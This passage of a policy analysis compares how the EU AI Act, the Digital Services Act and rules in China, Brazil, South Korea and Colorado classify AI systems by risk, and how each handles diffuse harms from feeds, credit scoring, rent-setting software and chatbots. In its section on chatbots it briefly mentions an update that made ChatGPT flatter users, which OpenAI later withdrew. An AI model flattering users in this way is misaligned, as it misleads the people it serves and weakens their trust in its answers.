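This was fast compared with the six cases, but it is weak evidence that the EU would react quickly to diffuse harm. The victims were identifiable, and each had suffered an obvious and serious wrong. The recitals describe the material as sexual violence and refer to "abuse at scale", but they give no count of the images because lawmakers didn't need one. A single image was enough to show the harm. With rents or loneliness, no single case proves harm, so the argument for acting depends on an estimate that the industry will dispute.

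Timing also helped. If the scandal had broken in 2025, before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers would have needed a separate proposal to add the ban. The Commission can't do so on its own, because its power under Article 7 covers only the high-risk list.

### The delay to the high-risk duties

The same regulation that added the ban also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses on the high-risk list moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI in products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

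The regulation's recitals give practical reasons, namely that the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*, which reposts a news report, describes pressure from businesses, which had complained that overlapping rules and red tape made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals. It also reports that critics accused the EU of caving in to big technology companies. These explanations are compatible, because missing standards make compliance more expensive and give companies a better case for delay.

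Of the six systems, the delay directly affects only credit scoring. An exception for older systems could matter more than the 16 extra months. A system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if its design later changes significantly. The exception applies to the type and model of a system, so it also covers copies sold after that date. If a company sells a scoring model to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to other banks for years without meeting the requirements. A competitor that launches a similar model in January 2028 has to meet them from the start.

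Whether the rules cover existing credit scores depends on what counts as a significant change. If retraining a model on new data counts as a change to its design, most scores will soon be covered, because lenders need to update their models as borrowers' behaviour changes. If it doesn't, companies have a reason to keep an old design and feed it new data, and they might not run the tests that could reveal uneven accuracy between groups. In the meantime, court rulings give people a right to an explanation of their score.

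### Supervision of the largest platforms

The regulation also gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. With some exceptions, the office also supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider made the underlying general-purpose model. It can demand access to a system, inspect a company's premises and impose fines. Daily penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate can reach 5% of their average daily turnover.

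These powers are strong, but they don't create new duties for feeds. The AI Office could investigate whether TikTok's feed breaks the ban on exploiting children's vulnerability, but it could not require TikTok to meet the standards for high-risk systems, because the feed isn't classified as high-risk. Platforms must report serious incidents to the AI Office only when they involve high-risk systems.

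For AI on the largest platforms, the recitals make the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry". That law may or may not fill the gap the AI Act leaves. This arrangement means the same institution will now see evidence gathered under both laws, but it may use evidence from one to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

### Reviews and guidelines

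The Act requires the Commission to assess each year whether the high-risk list and the list of banned practices need changes, and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council. Two of these reviews were due in the Act's first two years. By the end of July 2026, the list of bans had gained two entries, both after the Grok scandal, and the high-risk list covered the same uses as in 2024.

A yearly review can lead to new uses being listed within the eight areas, but the Commission doesn't have to report on whether to add new areas until 2 August 2028, and then every four years. It must also report on whether more kinds of AI should have transparency duties. If it decided in 2028 that the list needed an area for teenagers' mental health, it would still have to propose a change to the law and wait for Parliament and the Council to agree. The original Act took more than three years from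 proposal to entry into force.

To prepare for these reviews, the AI Office has to develop an "objective and participative" method for evaluating risk levels, based on the criteria in the Act. It could use this method to decide how to weigh the number of people affected against the severity of harm to each. The Act lists both among the criteria for adding a use but gives no rule for weighing them.

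Companies also need guidance on which systems are already high-risk. The Commission had to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. In May, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* still called them "upcoming". They matter most for borderline systems, such as a tool that only selects benefit files for checking, because the provider has to decide for itself whether the system is exempt. Even perfect guidelines would make little difference for feeds, moderation and rent-setting software, because guidelines cannot add systems to the high-risk list.

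## Other ways to sort AI systems by risk

A list of high-risk uses covers only the uses its drafters thought of. Lawmakers could instead sort AI systems by how many people they reach, how much they influence public opinion, or how much harm they actually cause. But broader criteria would also cover more harmless systems.

While preparing the AI Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would have no requirements under it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Out of 10,000 systems, that is 8,500. The table compares assessing all 8,500 with assessing only the 1% of them with the most users. Apart from the 85%, the numbers are invented, including the assumptions that an assessment costs €50,000, detects half of the harmful systems and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

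| | Assess all 8,500 | Assess the 85 with the most users |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | €425 million | €4.25 million |
| Harmful systems among them | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful systems found | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless systems wrongly flagged | 424 | about 4 |
| Cost per harmful system found | €42.5 million | €850,000 |

Assessing every AI system finds twice as many harmful ones but costs 100 times as much. That could still be worthwhile, since rent-setting software alone may cost American tenants over $1 billion a year. But assessors would have to be able to spot such harm, and economists needed years of rent data to do so.

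### Reach: the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies must update their user numbers at least every six months, and the European Commission uses these numbers to designate the services that the strictest duties cover. A designated service has four months to comply.

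The company must then assess its systemic (society-wide) risks, including those to elections, fundamental rights and children. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires this every year and before the launch of any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The company must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, for example by changing its recommender system, and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. It must also offer a version of its feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Approved researchers can request internal data, and other researchers can request data that are already publicly accessible.

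These duties cover political feeds, teenagers' feeds and moderation on the largest platforms. They don't cover credit bureaus or RealPage, which are not online platforms. Even if the law counted tenants as users, the tenants of 4.2 million flats would be far below the threshold.

If the DSA had applied in January 2018, Facebook would probably have had to assess its new formula before launch. The assessment might have missed the effect on political parties, as Facebook's own tests did. But by April 2019 the company's researchers had recorded the parties' complaints, so the next yearly assessment would have had to address them or leave out evidence the company already had. That could have shortened the more than three years Facebook took to change how it ranked political posts.

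The law was much slower with chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties start in January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The duties therefore start about 20 months after OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

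The designation may also miss the relevant part of the product. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation depends on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, but most people use the chat function, which doesn't always search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that chat is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI might have to study how ChatGPT selects news sources but not whether long personal conversations make people lonelier.

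Reach is also a crude measure of danger. The European Commission's list of designated services includes Wikipedia, with 151.1 million monthly users, and Google Maps, with 275.6 million. Both must produce yearly assessments, although the Commission has not opened proceedings against either. A social network that everyone in Sweden used would have fewer than 11 million users, so it would have none of the extra duties, even if it dominated Swedish politics.

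### What the published assessments leave out

Requiring companies to assess their own risks is useful only if they do it honestly and well, and the platforms have had little guidance. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined eight platforms' reports from 2024 and early 2025. It notes that no regulator had told the companies which method to use, and that each had chosen its own. Readers therefore can't tell whether a "medium" risk on TikTok is larger or smaller than one on YouTube. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Rebrean and colleagues, 2026) offers a decision tree that would make assessments of fundamental rights more consistent, but companies don't have to use it.

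After three years of reports, ECNL (2026), a legal nonprofit, complained that platforms often gave no relevant data to support their claims and did not explain how they had judged severity and likelihood. YouTube's report, for example, considers whether the site's design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children and lists screen-time limits among its safeguards. But KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, found that the report doesn't show whether those limits work. KGI also points to documents from US lawsuits in which TikTok staff expected time-management tools to have little effect on harmful use by minors.

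The reports on elections seem no better. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, written with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared the first two sets of reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate.

These critics campaign for stricter regulation, and they could read only the published versions, from which companies may remove confidential material that regulators see. They can also be out of date, because a company may wait up to three months after its audit report to release them, as Lawfare points out. A researcher who wanted to warn the public about a new version of a feed might not see the assessment until the company had replaced that version.

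### Enforcement so far

By early November 2026, the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Fine | Main failings |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | Misleading blue ticks, poor advertising records, no access to public data for researchers |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products |
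| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | Poor assessment of the same risk, and weak measures against it |

The two fines for bad assessments show that the Commission will check a company's own rating. Temu relied on general information about online shopping and did not properly examine whether its recommender system promoted illegal products, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for a campaign group. Ernicke reports in *Digital Services Act* that AliExpress underestimated the number of illegal products by relying on a single measure that covered only part of its moderation.

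But both companies run shopping sites, where inspectors can check whether a toy or charger is illegal. Harm from a feed is harder to prove, and the Commission has not yet fined a company over one. Its cases about the design of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram are still at the preliminary stage. In December 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok's handling of risks to Romania's presidential election, including manipulation of its recommender system, after a court annulled the first round (EFF describes the case). Almost two years later, the Commission had not fined anyone over an election. It opened an investigation into X's recommender system only in January 2026.

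A company can report a risk every year without reducing it. In the most recent case, the European Commission provisionally found on 3 December 2026 that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared on Facebook and Instagram billions of times. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) argues that Meta's first four annual assessments identified the risk, but that it remained largely unchanged. This is a diffuse harm of the severe but unlikely kind, since most people ignore such advertisements but a few lose their savings. Meta can still contest the finding.

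Companies can also challenge fines in court. X is trying to overturn its fine, and the US government has announced it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

### Would a high-risk listing have added anything?

There is a fairly strong argument that the AI Act doesn't need to list the largest feeds as high-risk, because the DSA already regulates them. The European Parliament's rejected amendment used the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, so it would not have covered smaller platforms. The DSA also names elections and mental well-being as risks and requires an outside audit, whereas the AI Act lets makers of most listed systems check their own compliance. The high-risk duties would not have started until December 2027.

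A listing would still have added pre-launch tests and technical records, which could have helped investigators learn what a ranking change was meant to do, but not how politicians responded to it. The DSA is therefore a reasonable substitute on paper. Whether it makes feeds safer is unknown, because more than three years after the first designations, no platform has had to change its feed under a final decision that the feed broke the law.

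### Influence on opinion: China's rules

China began by regulating the systems that the AI Act leaves out. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover software that personalises feeds, ranks posts, filters search results, generates content or schedules work such as food deliveries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued the rules with three other government bodies.

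The strictest duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning they could influence what people think or help people organise. The operator must file a self-assessment and details of the algorithm with the regulator within ten working days of launch. It must also undergo a security assessment.

Some of the rules resemble those that Western critics of social media want. Operators may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction, and they must regularly review their algorithms' results. Users can turn off personalisation and delete the labels a company has attached to them. The rules give special protection to children, older people and delivery workers. They also forbid companies from using people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

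Other provisions serve the state. Operators must promote "mainstream" values and "positive energy", and must show content that fits those values in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending searches. Only approved outlets may supply news. A government that fears protest worries about a system's ability to mobilise people, whether or not the protest would harm anyone. If that ability is the test, a feed that helped citizens expose a corrupt official could count as dangerous, while one that spread official falsehoods could pass.

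Rules like these would have covered Facebook's formula and teenagers' feeds from the day they launched. But they would also have given the government a say in which opinions a feed promotes. In Myanmar, where the army itself attacked the Rohingya, that power could have made matters worse.

A democracy could decide which systems need testing based on their influence on public opinion, without adopting China's duties on content. The regulator would still have to decide which changes in opinion count as harm. When X's ranking moved people to the right, some voters would have called that harm and others an improvement. A narrower rule could require platforms to publish how a ranking change alters the mix of posts, and let the public judge it.

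### Lists in Brazil, South Korea and Colorado

A draft of Brazil's AI bill treated software that large platforms use to recommend and distribute content as high-risk. Opposition senators saw this as a way to control speech, and the rapporteur removed it shortly before the Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text leaves rules on AI that recommends or moderates online content to separate legislation. As in the EU, the entry on recommender systems got through an early stage but was removed in the final negotiations.

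South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loan decisions, and requires companies to tell users when a product uses generative AI. Fines go up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. These limits keep uncertainty low for firms, but a fine of that size would matter little to a large company.

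Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, applied to "consequential decisions" in areas such as jobs, loans, insurance and housing. Because it included decisions that affect the cost of housing, it might have covered rent-setting software, which the other lists miss. But the main duty it imposed was to protect people from discrimination, and a program that overcharges every tenant by $25 does not discriminate. Lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after companies objected to the burden.

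The table shows how these schemes would treat the six systems.

| System | Digital Services Act | China's 2022 rules | South Korea | Colorado, as passed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political feeds | Yes, on the largest platforms | Yes | No | No |
| Teenagers' feeds | Yes, on the largest platforms | Yes, with extra duties for minors | No | No |
| Content moderation | Yes, on the largest platforms | Not directly | No | No |
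| Credit scoring | No | Probably not | Yes, for loan decisions | Yes, for discrimination |
| Rent-setting software | No | Probably not | No | Possibly, for discrimination |
| General-purpose chatbots | ChatGPT's search, from January 2027 | Yes, along with later rules on generative AI | Disclosure | Disclosure |

The Korean and Colorado lists have much the same gaps as the AI Act's, because they also start from important decisions about individuals. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) similarly say that AI policy in general tends to target acute risks rather than pervasive harms to society.

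### Treating AI like pollution

In the 2021 article that separated individual, collective and societal harm, Smuha proposed borrowing from environmental law. A factory's smoke may harm each neighbour too little for anyone to sue, so environmental law doesn't rely only on victims to enforce it. Smuha wanted compulsory assessments of AI's effects on society, with a chance for the public to comment, and independent monitoring of those effects. People would also have the right to get information, take part in decisions and go to court without proving personal harm.

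This would help most with political feeds, because a voter who doesn't use Facebook could challenge a formula that had made every party's campaign nastier. It would also help tenants, who can't easily tell whether they have overpaid.

The comparison with pollution is weakest on measurement. An inspector can measure the soot in a litre of air, and scientists broadly agree that soot is harmful, but there is no comparable unit for the quality of public debate. If anyone could sue over damage to public debate, companies with harmless products might face lawsuits from political opponents or competitors. A court could limit this by requiring evidence of a measurable effect at the start of a case, but that would exclude the harms that are hardest to measure.

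### Several criteria instead of one threshold

A law could combine reach with other features. China's 2022 rules already require regulators to grade services by their influence on opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of their data and degree of interference in users' behaviour. Raman and colleagues also want lawmakers to set the scope of duties carefully to avoid overburdening smaller companies.

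Suppose a law required an assessment if a system met at least two of these three conditions:

- It affects at least a million people.
- Those people can't realistically avoid it.
- Outsiders can't measure its effects without the operator's data.

This rule would cover all six systems. Credit scoring and rent-setting software meet the first two conditions, and the others meet the first and third. But the rule would also cover Gmail's spam filter and a popular music app. Requiring all three conditions would exclude those two, but the law might then cover only teenagers' feeds, and only if a court accepted that teenagers can't leave while their friends stay. It would exclude credit scoring and rent-setting software because outsiders have measured their effects without the operators' data.

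Criteria are also easy to fit to cases whose outcome is known, so a fair test would apply them to systems that nobody has studied yet. Companies would object that they can count their users but can't be sure how a regulator will interpret "realistically avoid". Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty by letting a company ask for a binding answer before launch.

### Monitoring and automatic re-rating

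Regulators could also give a system a low rating at first and raise it if monitoring finds harm. Paz favours a similar approach, in which regulators would test a policy in simulations, watch what happened after they adopted it, and revise it. An automatic trigger would go further by moving a system to a stricter tier without a new vote, which would leave less time for lobbying.

The method suits harms that are easy to count. For example, a platform could have independent reviewers recheck a random sample of removed posts each month, and stricter duties could apply if more than 10% of the removals were wrong. A check on sudden changes in credit scores might have caught Equifax's fault within days rather than three weeks.

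Small effects on mood or attitudes would be much harder to monitor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, roughly the effect of leaving Facebook, researchers need about 4,400 people in each of two groups. For 0.03 standard deviations, about the effect of better feeds on political hostility, they need about 17,400 in each group. A large platform could easily run either trial, but a start-up with 20,000 users would have too few for the second. Both trials would also miss any effect that reaches both groups, such as nastier political campaigns.

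Automatic triggers would produce false alarms too. If regulators tested 1,000 harmless systems a year at the usual two-sided 5% threshold, about 25 would look harmful by chance. Requiring a second test before re-rating would remove nearly all of these, but it would also delay action on harmful systems. If the operator collected the data, it might choose a measure on which its product does well. Raman and colleagues support gathering more information because public audits have sometimes led companies to change their products, but they warn that information doesn't guarantee accountability.

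### Liability after the fact

Liability law doesn't require AI systems to have a risk rating. Makers pay for harm after their systems cause it, and makers of harmless systems have no reports to write. Lawsuits also reveal evidence that regulators may never have requested, such as the TikTok documents on time-management tools.

The EU is extending this approach to software. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for medically recognised damage to their mental health, so a teenager whose depression resulted from a defective app might have a claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as inflated rent, or a slight increase in loneliness that no doctor would diagnose. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal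 that would have made some claims over AI easier to prove.

Liability also comes late. Instagram launched in 2010, and the first verdict in an individual case over its effect on a user's mental health came in 2026. A company that expects to pay for only part of the damage, many years later, has a weak incentive to prevent it. In the RealPage case, the renters' settlements came to about 4% of the lower estimate of the overcharge. If that estimate is right, landlords could pay such a settlement and still keep most of the extra rent. A regulator could base a fine on the total overcharge without finding each tenant, but its estimate of that total would have to survive an appeal.
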